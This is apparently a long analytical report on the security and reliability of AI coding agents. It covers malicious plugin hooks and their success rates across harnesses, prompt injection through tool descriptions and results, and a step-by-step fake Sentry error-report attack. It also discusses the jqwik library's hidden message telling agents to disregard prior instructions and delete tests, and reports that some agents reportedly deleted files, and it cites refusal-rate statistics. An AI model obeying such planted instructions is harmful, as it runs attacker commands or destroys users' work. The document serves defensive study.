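In a September 2026 preprint, Li and colleagues measured what happens after a hostile hook is in place. Their 40 test cases cover ten kinds of attack goal, including stealing credentials, changing source code and gaining extra privileges. A program they call HookPry translated each case into the hook format of the harness under test. They ran each case on 25 combinations of seven harnesses and five model backends, for a total of 1,000 runs.

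In each run they started the harness, loaded the hook, submitted a request that should trigger it, and looked for the effect with checks outside the harness. A run counted as a success only if it passed every check they had set for that case in advance, so a started process or a finished tool call was not enough.

By that standard, 770 runs succeeded, 34 passed some of the checks, and 196 failed. No harness explicitly blocked the attack in any run.

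| Harness | Runs | Full successes | Success rate | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 120 | 111 | 92.5% | 7.1 points |
| WorkBuddy | 120 | 109 | 90.8% | 9.4 points |
| OpenCode | 160 | 145 | 90.6% | 4.5 points |
| OpenClaw | 160 | 131 | 81.9% | 1.1 points |
| OpenHarness | 120 | 86 | 71.7% | 9.6 points |
| Codex CLI | 160 | 104 | 65.0% | 0 points |
| Claude Code | 160 | 84 | 52.5% | 2.5 points |

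The harnesses blocked none of the runs. Li and colleagues write in their introduction that the model blocked none, but they define a "blocked" verdict as interception by the harness. The model could not have refused the command because it never received it.

Most of the unsuccessful runs seem to have failed for a mundane reason. The hook fired in about 82% of all runs, so in roughly 180 of the 230 that fell short, it probably never started. In others the command ran but met an ordinary restriction. Attacks that needed a continuing network connection to an outside controller succeeded in 41.7% of runs, averaged over the harnesses, and attacks that needed to leave something permanent on the machine succeeded in 55.3%. Gaining privileges and stealing computing power, which depend less on either, both worked in more than 93%. (The figures on which hooks started are not entirely consistent. For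 theft of computing power in Claude Code, the preprint reports full success in every run but a started mechanism in only 87.5%.)

A few kinds of attack account for much of Claude Code's low rate, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of how well each harness defends itself. Altering source code, for instance, succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with Claude Code and in all 16 with Codex CLI. Li and colleagues attribute differences between harnesses mainly to how each one registers hooks, grants permissions and isolates processes, but they give no specific reason for this one. A small change to the test cases might have closed the gap. Even in the harness with the lowest rate, the attack succeeded more than half the time.

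The choice of model made little difference in three of the harnesses. In Codex CLI, each of the four models gave 26 successes in 40. In OpenHarness, the rate ranged from 62.5% with GitHub Copilot to 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. Li and colleagues attribute this range to the events the hooks were attached to. If a hook runs only on a certain tool call, a model that rarely makes that call will rarely trigger it.

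All of these rates assume that the victim has already installed the plugin and received the update. The chance that a particular developer comes to harm is closer to

*P*(harm) = *P*(installs the plugin) × *P*(receives the update | installed) × *P*(attack works | both).

Li and colleagues estimated only the last factor. The other factors could be small for an obscure plugin and large for a popular one whose maintainer loses control of an account. They list only Claude Code, OpenClaw, OpenHarness and Codex CLI as harnesses in which they studied hooks from versioned plugins. The three highest rates come from other products, so it is less clear that an ordinary update would deliver the hook there.

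The runs used disposable environments with fake files and credentials. This was responsible, but the results might differ on a company laptop. For instance, a firewall that rejects unknown addresses could stop much of the data theft, though a real laptop may also hold far more worth stealing. When the authors released the preprint, they had reported their findings to all the affected vendors and were still waiting for replies, so it contains no vendor's explanation of which behaviour was deliberate.

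### Commands compared with text

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues attempted each of 50 targets from MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, in two ways. In the first, the hook carried out the harmful action directly. In the second, the hook added the malicious description to the model's context, and the effect occurred only if the model then called a simulated tool. Both versions used Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

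The direct commands succeeded on 46 of the 50 targets, or 92%. The text succeeded on 28, or 56%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model, which has to go along with the text but plays no part in the direct command. They are right about the mechanism, but the 36-point gap overstates the model's contribution. In 12 of the 22 failures, the hook that should have delivered the text never started. The model therefore received the malicious text and did not act as the attacker wanted in at most 10 cases. Of the 38 texts that did arrive, 28 worked (about 74%), which reduces the gap to about 18 percentage points.

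Even those 10 were not necessarily refusals. The model may have overlooked the text, chosen another tool or run into the two-minute time limit, and the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

The timing of the hooks might also explain part of the remaining gap. The text versions used five different events, from the start of the session to the moment the model finishes. Text that arrives when the work is nearly done can change less of it.

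The preprint's statistical test gives a *p*-value of about 7 in a trillion, but this overstates the strength of the evidence because the test treats the 92% as an exactly known rate, when that figure also comes from only 50 attempts. A better test would have compared the two outcomes for each target. Still, the 95% confidence intervals (81.2–96.8% for commands and 42.3–68.8% for text) do not overlap, so there is little doubt that the direct version was more effective in this setup. It is unclear how much of the difference the model caused.

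The main experiment found a 52.5% success rate for Claude Code, so the 92% is also not a general rate for it. The gap is more likely due to the choice of targets than to the different model, because changing the model in the main experiment moved Claude Code's results by only a few points.

For a defender, the practical lesson is that a more careful model could have lowered the 28 but not the 46.

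Li and colleagues used the 46 successes as a baseline to work out what the attack depends on. They report that the success rate would fall from 92% to zero if new hooks did not inherit the user's trust in the plugin, or if the attack were not translated into the harness's own hook format. They put the rate at 75.6% without their work on the plugin's name and description, which affects how easily people find it.

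These three figures come from analysis, not new attack runs. The 75.6% is an estimate, and the zeros follow from the definitions, since a hook that the harness refuses to load cannot do anything. The analysis does identify inherited trust as necessary for the attack, and requiring approval for each changed hook is an obvious way to remove that trust. But it provides no evidence about how people would respond to the approval prompt. The developer with the release-notes plugin might approve the new hook as readily as the original install.

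### What scanners found

Another way to catch a hostile hook is to examine the package before anything runs. Li and colleagues assembled 40 malicious packages, one for each of their test cases, and 40 harmless ones that used the same hook events. They removed comments and names that would have revealed which packages were malicious, then ran three scanners on all 80.

| Scanner | Malicious packages found, of 40 | False alarms, of 40 |
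|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep, with five general rules | 19 | 0 |
| HookPolicy, with eight rules for hooks | 20 | 0 |
| All three together | 21 | 0 |

Defender's score is not very surprising, since Defender is a general antivirus program. A hook that copies a file or changes a setting uses the same commands as much legitimate software, and it is harmful mostly because the user didn't ask for it.

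The result for HookPolicy is more discouraging, because Li and colleagues wrote its rules themselves, specifically for hooks, and it still missed half of the attacks. Adding Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, caught only one more package, since HookPolicy had already caught the other 18 that Semgrep found. Of the 40 packages, 19 got past all three scanners.

The researchers also chose the five Semgrep rules, so the 19 is a result for those rules, and Semgrep might do better with others. They did not test commercial scanners built for agent plugins, or tools that run a package in isolation and monitor what it does.

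The scanner raised no false alarms, but the test included only 40 harmless packages, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.8%. Those packages were also synthetic and simple, while real plugins often have good reasons to read configuration files or contact a server from a hook. A scanner strict enough to catch the 19 packages this one missed might flag many of these legitimate plugins too.

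## Outside text that steers the model's tool calls

Injected text can steer an agent's tool calls once it reaches the model's context, whereas a malicious hook must first be added to someone's configuration. Agents take in text from many sources, including web pages, downloaded files, error logs and tool descriptions written by third parties. Whether injected text leads to an action depends on both the model and the harness.

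### Instructions and data in one context

Many programs can keep commands separate from data. For example, a programmer can send a database its query and a customer's name separately, and the database will then never execute the name as a command, whatever the customer typed.

Language models have no such separation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, write a model's input as

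*p* ⊕ *T*, *q*, *O*

where *p* is the system prompt, *T* is the list of tool names and descriptions, *q* is the user's request, and *O* is the record of earlier tool results. The symbol ⊕ means that the harness joins two texts end to end. A sentence in any of these parts can influence the next tool call.

Harnesses label the parts of a model's input, and companies train models to give more weight to the user's messages than to a tool's output. This training makes a model tend to favor the user's messages, but nothing in the model checks where a sentence came from before the model acts on it.

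A rule against following instructions in tool results would not work, because agents often need to follow them. A developer who asks an agent to install a library wants it to follow the library's installation instructions. An agent repairing a failing build has to act on an error message, which may recommend a command. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write an instruction that appears to serve it.

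Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) says that agents "cannot" tell data from instructions, and calls this "a limitation of the models themselves" that no change of configuration can fix. John Cranney of Secure Code Warrior, a secure-programming platform, told Fortune (2025) that no model provider had yet solved prompt injection, so every new input to an agent is another possible route for an attack. Both companies sell security products, and Tenet's claim is too strong, because models differ enormously in how often they follow planted text. However, none of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested resisted every kind.

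The effect of planted text also depends on where it enters the context. A tool definition is there before the model chooses a tool, so text in it can change which tool the model picks. Text in a tool's result arrives after a call and can change what the agent does next.

### Text in tool definitions

Suppose the developer with the old build files has connected two MCP servers that can clean up a project, one from their own team and one from a public directory. The public server's tool has almost the same name as the team's tool, and its description calls it the best choice for any clean-up job. Since the model has only the tools' definitions to go by, that claim may be enough to make it pick the public server's tool.

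A tool's description can also contain an explicit instruction, such as to shut down a certain program before starting work. The model might carry out that instruction by calling a different, legitimate tool. The attacker's tool would then never run, so an investigator who looked only for calls to it would find nothing.

A tool's list of arguments is a third means by which outside text can steer the model. A tool that looks up a park's opening hours could include an argument for the calling model's name. The model fills it in, and whoever runs the server receives information that the task didn't require.

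Zhang and colleagues built MCP Security Bench to measure attacks like these. They took 304 working tools from Smithery, a public platform for MCP servers, and altered copies of them to make 405 attack tools. They combined these with 65 ordinary tasks, such as searching for research papers, and six harmful goals, such as changing stored data. This produced 2,000 test cases covering 12 types of attack. The attacker in the tests controls an MCP server and can plant text in outside sources, but cannot change the model or the user's request. The tools actually ran, and the researchers judged success by inspecting the workspace afterwards.

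The attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time, averaged over ten models and all 12 types. A classifier for risky calls reduced this to 28.69%, but the agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks.

The benchmark pairs each misleading tool name or description with a second attack that does the damage, and counts a success only if both work. Its results therefore give only a lower limit on how often the misleading name or description changed the model's choice of tool.

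When a promotional description was paired with an unnecessary argument, the attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 86.25% of cases, so GPT-5 must have called the promoted tool at least that often, even though an honest tool was also available. When the same kind of description was paired with a false error message, the attack succeeded in only 1.25% of cases. GPT-5 almost never obeyed false errors, so the second rate is very weak evidence of which tool it chose.

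Similar names appear to be less effective than promotional descriptions. When each was combined with the same false errors, similar names succeeded in 14.62% of cases on average and promotional descriptions in 30.38%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that combined attacks are stronger than their parts, which was true when they combined an instruction in a tool description with a deceptive result. But each attack that began with a promotional description was less effective than its second part alone, probably because the model sometimes chose the legitimate tool.

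### Text in tool results

Tool results can carry text from almost anywhere. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight coding agents, which they left unnamed because the vendors were still dealing with the flaws. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model to see what entered the context. Planted text could get in through file contents in all eight agents, and also through directory listings, so even a file's name can carry an instruction. File contents could enter when the agent read a file or when the user merely viewed one.

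All eight agents also accepted text from MCP tool descriptions and from rule files, which are standing instructions stored in the project. Seven loaded the rule files without notifying the user. By combining such entry points with other flaws, Lee and colleagues were able, without any user approval, to run commands of their choice in five agents and extract arbitrary data from four.

Hook output is another source, as in the HookPry tests described earlier.

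MCP Security Bench includes two kinds of deceptive result. In one, the tool's output looks like a new message from the user, and in the other it looks like an error message with instructions the model must supposedly follow to make the tool work. For six of the ten models, the table compares these with the two attacks through tool definitions that the benchmark tested on their own.

| Model | Instruction in a description | Unnecessary argument | Result posing as the user | Result posing as an error |
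|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.62% | 95.00% | 91.80% | 64.92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 98.75% | 63.93% | 27.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.46% | 36.25% | 7.54% | 19.02% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.36% | 92.50% | 65.57% | 85.25% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.89% | 93.75% | 46.89% | 65.90% |
| GPT-5 | 48.85% | 98.75% | 0.33% | 1.31% |
| Average of all ten | 20.21% | 76.50% | 45.69% | 39.21% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini have opposite weaknesses. GPT-5 ignored nearly all the deceptive tool results but followed almost half of the instructions in tool descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini ignored most of the descriptions and followed the results. GPT-5's training may have taught it to treat tool output as untrusted, but not the system prompt, which is where the benchmark puts tool descriptions. The benchmark doesn't test that explanation, but it does show that a model's resistance at one entry point poorly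 predicts its resistance at another.

The columns are harder to compare with each other because the tests of descriptions included honest tools and the tests of deceptive results did not. The high rates for unnecessary arguments may also be less worrying than they sound. In the paper's example, the tool asks for the model's name, which is not very sensitive, so the rates may mostly reflect how readily models supply the arguments a tool requests.

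In another test, a legitimate tool retrieves text that someone else has planted in an outside source. The average success rate was 20%, but it ranged from 0% for five models to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Every model's score is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per model. This is probably the most common situation in practice, but the benchmark provides little evidence on it.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable. Across the ten models, task completion and attack success rates rise together, with a correlation of about 0.8. But GPT-5 completed 84% of its tasks and had a below-average attack success rate. The attacks also require the model to call tools correctly, so a weak model may look safe because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

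None of the ten models dates from 2026. Two cases from May and June 2026 provide evidence about newer models, but neither is a benchmark.

### False error reports in Sentry

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. When a web page crashes, the visitor's browser sends the report, so the page has to contain a key for submitting it. Anyone can use the key to send reports, but not to read them. Coding agents can read the reports through Sentry's MCP server.

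In June 2026 Tenet Security described how an attacker could use this arrangement.

1. The attacker copies the key from a company's website and submits a false error report.
2. The report contains text formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error.
3. A developer at the company asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors.
4. The agent fetches the reports, and the false one enters its context.
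5. The model proposes the command in the supposed advice, and the harness runs it with the developer's privileges.

The developer doesn't install anything or open a suspicious file. Each step is permitted, since the agent is supposed to read Sentry's reports and run commands. Tenet says this is why firewalls and similar defences miss the attack.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. All of them could receive a false report, but the count doesn't show how many have an agent that reads such reports.

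Tenet also reports that the attack worked 85% of the time in controlled tests on agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. This is a vendor's figure, and accounts differ on what it measures. The Hacker News (2026) says that Tenet tested more than 100 organisations, while TechSpective (2026) and SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* say that agents at more than 100 organisations acted on the false report. On the first reading there may have been as few as 85 or so successes, and on the second Tenet must have tested at least 118 organisations. The single figure also hides any differences between the products. Tenet sells runtime protection for agents, and argues that runtime is the only point left at which to stop the attack.

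Even if the true rate is well below 85%, a company that receives hundreds of reports a day would have reason to worry, because one false report could be enough to cause harm.

According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents ran Tenet's code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. That instruction helps only if the model recognises the text as untrusted, and Tenet had made its text look like advice from Sentry.

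Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Hacker News, Sentry acknowledged the issue but declined to fix it, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string. The filter should stop an exact copy of Tenet's test but not a reworded one.

Sentry's position seems reasonable for the service that receives the reports, because it has to accept messages from unknown browsers and a real error message can contain almost any text. The position is less convincing for the MCP server, where Sentry controls how the reports look when they reach an agent. The server could at least keep a reporter's text from imitating Sentry's own advice, although a persuasive message might still mislead the model. The Next Web points out that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk, so a fix at Sentry would block only one route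 for injected instructions.

### A testing library with a message for agents

The second case involves jqwik, a library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0 with an added message telling coding agents to disregard their previous instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code. Link opposes generative AI and did not want agents to use the library.

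Whenever someone ran their tests, the library printed the message followed by control codes that erase the line on a terminal. A person watching the terminal would not see the message, but a program that captured the raw output would receive all of it. Many harnesses capture raw output and put it in the model's context. If an agent had deleted the tests, nothing on the developer's screen would have explained why.

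Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) notes that the release involved no exploit or stolen credentials. The maintainer wrote the message on purpose and published it normally. The message was dangerous only where someone's setup fed the test output back to an agent.

Ramon Batllet, a Java developer, noticed the message and raised it with the project. Jacobs reports in *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents into deleting* that Batllet observed Claude identify the instruction and ignore it, and warned that a less robust agent might not. A report filed with Anthropic on 27 May describes one such session, in which Claude Code with Opus 4.7 told the user about the message on the first test run and traced it to the library.

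Playtech's *Experimentul care a păcălit AI-ul* says several agents followed the instruction and removed important files, but it doesn't identify the agents or the projects, so it is unclear whether any agent obeyed. Playtech also reports that a later version of the library merely tells agents not to use it.

Link meant the instruction as a protest, but it put other people's work at risk. Jacobs quotes the security researcher HD Moore, who objected that it probably applied beyond the library to users' own tests. A developer who asks an agent to run tests hasn't authorised it to delete them.

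### What depends on the model and what on the harness

Tenet reports that Claude Code ran the command contained in a false error report, while Batllet found that Claude ignored the message from jqwik. The model version or settings could explain the difference, but the two texts were also very different.

| | False report in Sentry | Message in jqwik |
|---|---|---|
| Who could plant it | Anyone with the public key | The library's maintainer |
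| How it fitted the user's request | It appeared to offer the fix the user wanted | It called for deleting the tests the user wanted to run |
| Reported outcome | Agents ran the code in 85% of tests, by the vendor's count | Claude ignored it, and reports of deletions elsewhere are unconfirmed |
| What the harness could change | Ask before running an unfamiliar command | Remove erased text from the output, or block the deletion |

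The jqwik message was easy to recognise as an attack because it said it was overriding earlier instructions and then gave a destructive command. The false report contained no request that conflicted with the task. Claude's success with jqwik is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a better disguised instruction.

The harness can change the outcome even if the model's response stays the same. Propelex, a company blog that discusses Tenet's work secondhand, says the only agents that escaped were those that happened to ask for confirmation before running unfamiliar commands. If that is right, the models may have followed the false report in nearly every test, more often than the 85% suggests, and the harness may have stopped most of the attacks that failed. But a confirmation prompt protects the developer only if they refuse, and a command that looks like Sentry's advice might convince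 them too.

If the harness had processed jqwik's output as a terminal does, the control codes would have removed the message before it reached the model. If the message had reached a model that obeyed it, a permission rule or a read-only test folder could still have prevented at least the obvious forms of deletion.

When Fortune asked about the security of coding tools, a Google spokesperson also said that the state of guardrails depends heavily on the environment that hosts the model. Google has an interest in saying so because it supplies models to other firms, but the two cases support the claim. Testing a model alone can't establish that a product is safe, and a harness that was adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor.

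### Checking that the tool was offered

Before running a tool call, every harness should confirm that it offered the named tool to the agent making the call, however well the model resists injected text.

This is needed because the tool's name in a call is only text. The model normally picks from the definitions it has received, but it can produce any name, including one that it read in a file. The harness may also contain more tools than it has offered the model. For example, it might withhold its editing tools while the agent is planning, or give a subagent only the tools for reading.

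Suppose a harness hides its `write_file` tool during planning by leaving the definition out of the context. The model then reads a planted instruction to call `write_file` and follows it. If the harness looks up the name among all its installed tools, it finds a match and could change the file, because hiding the definition made the call less likely but didn't forbid it. If the harness looks only among the tools it offered for that step, it rejects the call.

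Lee and colleagues treat tool calling as a separate part of their security analysis because flaws there can allow arbitrary tool calls. Before running a call, the harness checks that the tool's name exactly matches one on the current list, checks the arguments against the tool's schema, and then applies its permission rules. If the name isn't on the list, the harness returns an error to the model. It shouldn't guess the closest match, because that could turn an invalid call into a real action.

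The harness also has to distinguish intended tool calls from text that only looks like them. Some harnesses might find calls by searching the model's reply for text in a certain format. If the model quotes a file that contains such text, perhaps to warn the user about it, the harness could mistake the quotation for a call. Putting tool calls in a separate field that ordinary text cannot fill avoids this.

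Claude Code includes the server's name in each tool's name, which prevents confusion between two tools that are both called `search`. A flattering description can still lead the model to choose the wrong server's tool.

The check also can't stop an attack that uses a tool the harness offered. In one attack in MCP Security Bench, a tool returns text claiming that it has been replaced and directing the model to another tool, which then requests an unnecessary argument. This attack succeeded in 53.75% of cases on average. The second tool and the command line that the agents used to run Tenet's code were both on the list of offered tools.

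## How models pick the wrong tool without an attacker

A model can pick the wrong tool even when no tool definition is deceptive and nobody has injected instructions. The wrong tool is usually one that the harness offered.

### How a model chooses

A model writes its reply one token (a small piece of text) at a time, computing each from everything in the context so far. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes selection as a function that takes the request and the tools' definitions and returns a tool or ⊥ (no call). In a call like the one that deleted `build/`, the tool's name comes before its arguments, so the model has chosen a tool before it writes the folder's name. Unless the model reasons in writing first, it has no separate step for comparing the tools.

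When a model picks the wrong tool, it has usually still attended to the right tool's definition. In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) measured attention, roughly the weight a model gives each part of its context as it produces a token. When models failed on a standard function-calling test, the correct tool's definition had received the most attention 80% of the time, against 21% by chance. Moving or repeating that definition fixed at most 23% of the failures, while adjusting the model's internal calculation at the moment of choice fixed 59–91%. Chen tested these adjustments on models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the largest models may behave differently.

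Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, report a similar gap in deciding whether to call a tool at all. The models' internal states indicated whether a task needed a tool, but the models often called one even when it didn't.

### Six kinds of error

The examples below use the project with the `build/` and `release/` folders.

| Error | Example | Usual effect |
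|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The model calls a tool that clears old releases instead of one that clears compiler output | Depends on the tool |
| Needless call | Asked what `rm -r` means, the model first lists the project's files | Lost time and money |
| Skipped call | The model reports the size of `build/` without measuring it | A wrong answer, and perhaps a later action based on it |
| Tool that does not exist | The model calls `clean_folder`, but the tool's name is `clean_build` | An error message |
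| Right tool, wrong arguments | The model tells the deletion tool to remove `release/` | Can be severe |
| Right tool, too early | The model deletes `build/` while another program is still using it | Can be severe |

The damage depends mostly on what the tool can do. A needless file listing wastes a few seconds, but calling a publishing tool by mistake shows customers unfinished work.

Calls to tools that don't exist are the easiest to stop. In the *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) experiments, the harness rejected a call to an unavailable tool on 2.3% of turns. The model chose an available tool on the next turn in 78% of those cases and asked the user for clarification in the rest.

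A harness can also reject some wrong arguments. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the errors a harness can detect from the tools' schemas alone, including missing fields, invented fields and values of the wrong type. But `release/` is a valid folder name, so no schema would exclude it. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with people, accounts and calendar events. If a user has two colleagues named Anna, an email to the wrong one is still a well-formed call.

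Calls made too early also pass such checks. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that an agent with no extra structure often changed records before logging the verification that its instructions required. According to *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), premature actions keep even frontier models below 50% consistent success on CAR-bench tasks that require resolving an ambiguity.

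Models differ in which errors they make. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Thinking had a refusal rate of 24.56% and a wrong-tool rate of 8.02%, while Grok 4's rates were 3.72% and 24.07%. A developer could reasonably prefer Gemini for an agent that can delete things, though its more frequent refusals would annoy users.

### What leads a model to the wrong tool

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on single tool calls, then altered one part of the process at a time. The models succeeded in 97.9% of the unaltered cases. Their success rate fell to 91.8% when the tools had obscure names, vague descriptions or unclear boundaries, and to 77.3% when the user's request was indirect, incomplete or contradictory.

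Obscure tool names can be easy to fix. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 21 of 30 cases with altered tool definitions, and in all 30 once Zheng and colleagues put a readable alias beside each name. Errors are harder to prevent when two tools do almost the same thing. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites guidance from Anthropic that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names.

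It is less clear how often users face such a choice. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 working MCP servers and found that only 2.8% had descriptions nearly identical to another tool's, always on the same server. But people don't install servers at random, and someone who works with email all day may well connect two email servers. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found 169 tools called `send_email` across five MCP registries, with 78 different sets of parameters.

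Those parameters also affect which tool the model chooses. Li, Qiao and Gao gave five models a choice of several tools that did the same job but differed in one respect. Changing the parameters shifted the models' choices more than changing the names or descriptions did. When an email tool's `to` field was renamed `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool only 1–10% of the time. Renaming the field `receiver` left the rate at 35–51%. The models probably avoided `recipient_id` because it suggests an internal number, while the request gave an email address.

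**Position in the list.** When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92–100% of trials. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) also found strong order effects, although some models favoured a later position in some conditions. The preference for the first tool disappeared when the request gave the models a reason to choose. When the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it came second.

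A tool's position in the list therefore matters most when the request fits more than one tool. If a team has two servers with the same tools, one for its test system and one for its live system, an agent told to "deploy the new version" may use whichever server the harness lists first.

These are also the most recent tests, from August and September 2026. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Most of them are not their makers' strongest models, and written reasoning might well make them less likely to favor the tool in the first position.

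**Unstated preconditions.** A deletion tool's definition rarely includes the requirement that no other program be using the folder. *StateMirror* (2026) treats a coding agent's call as hallucinated if it depends on an assumption about the workspace that is false at that moment. Such a call can have the right tool name and valid arguments, and it might have been correct earlier.

**Long contexts.** *HumanMCP* (2026) found that accuracy fell by about 10 points in three small, older models when the number of tools rose from 10 to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, dropped from 98.4% to 88.2%. A long interaction history can reduce performance more than a long tool list. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites a study in which web agents' success fell from 40–50% to under 10% when the same task came with a long history, mainly because the agents lost track of the objective.

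Altered tool output did the most harm in ToolRobustBench, lowering average success to 45.5%. Average success was only 14.2% when the output was missing evidence. This figure is partly unfair to the models, because a person who checked 60 of these cases could recover at least part of the answer in only 68% of them, and in 7 of the 20 hardest. Still, the best model recovered the answer in only 27.8% of cases.

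A tool's response can also differ from the real state, a problem that *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines. For example, if a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, an agent that treats the timeout as a failure and tries again will pay twice, even though both calls used the right tool and arguments.

### Canary tools

An ordinary benchmark can count wrong tool choices without showing their causes. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) therefore planted tools that each test for one specific mistake. They made six flawed versions of each of 12 working tools for weather, mathematics, files, search and databases.

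Eight models attempted 120 tasks under three conditions: with no canaries, with canaries chosen for the task, and with all six types. Each model repeated each condition three times with the tools in a different order, for a total of 8,640 runs. The table gives the share of tasks on which a model called the planted tool at least once when the canaries were chosen for the task. "Hosted models" are the six that the researchers used through commercial services.

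| Canary | What is wrong with it | Six hosted models, average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mirage | Its description boasts of power that the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |
| Prerequisite blindness | It requires a login that its description omits | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Granularity trap | It handles only one fixed case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
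| Semantic decoy | It returns old stored data, as its description states | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Temporal decoy | Its name or description carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
| Parameter trap | It requires a key that the agent doesn't have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |

The hosted models avoided most of the canaries but sometimes called those with boastful descriptions. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of the ordinary converter. GPT-4.1 called such tools on 57.9% of the tasks that included one, which accounts for nearly half of the 21.6% average. Its rate was still 49.2% when the wording was more modest.

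These choices may not be mistakes. The model can't test a tool's claims before calling it, and a person who wants an accurate conversion might also choose the "advanced" converter. In another run, a user asked for the forecast in Mumbai, and Claude Opus 4.8 called a tool that only gives forecasts for Mumbai. The study counts this as a failure to match the tool to the task, though the choice doesn't seem to have harmed the user.

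The differences between models are large enough to survive such quibbles.

| Model | Runs with a canary call, of 360 | Share of those in which it later called a correct tool | Tasks completed, all 360 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 36% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34 | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 110 | 55% | 64% |
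| Qwen3-8B | 144 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 162 | 18% | 23% |

Anand and Chattaraj conclude that a model's tier doesn't guarantee safe tool choice. GPT-4.1 chose tools less safely than the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and Google's cheaper model called fewer canary tools than its stronger one. But the study covered two models from each of three companies, so it can't separate the effect of tier from that of the company's training.

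Adding all six canary types to every task made most hosted models less likely to call a canary. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that seeing many odd tools makes capable models read descriptions more carefully. Another possible explanation is that each type now also appeared on tasks for which the researchers had not chosen it, where it may have been less tempting. Qwen3-8B became more likely to call canaries, doing so in 293 of 360 runs.

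### ToolFailBench

The canaries test which tool a model picks, while *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether a model calls a tool when it should and whether it uses the result. Of the benchmark's 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, 750 require a tool and 250 need only a direct answer. The tool returns a value that deliberately differs from the one the model probably remembers, so the answer shows which value the model used. A rule-based program and two other language models classified each response by majority vote.

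Soni reports full results for 19 models, of which these are six.

| Model | Correct tool use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented data | Needless call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
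| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The last column covers the 250 questions that needed no tool, and the others cover the remaining 750. Grok-4.3 scored highest of the 19 models. Skipping the tool was the most common failure in every model except Llama-3.1-8B.

Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B called tools almost regardless of need. The 8B model made a valid call on about 79% of the questions that required one and 98% of those that didn't. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as Llama-3.1-70B, made no needless calls, so size doesn't explain the Llama models' behavior.

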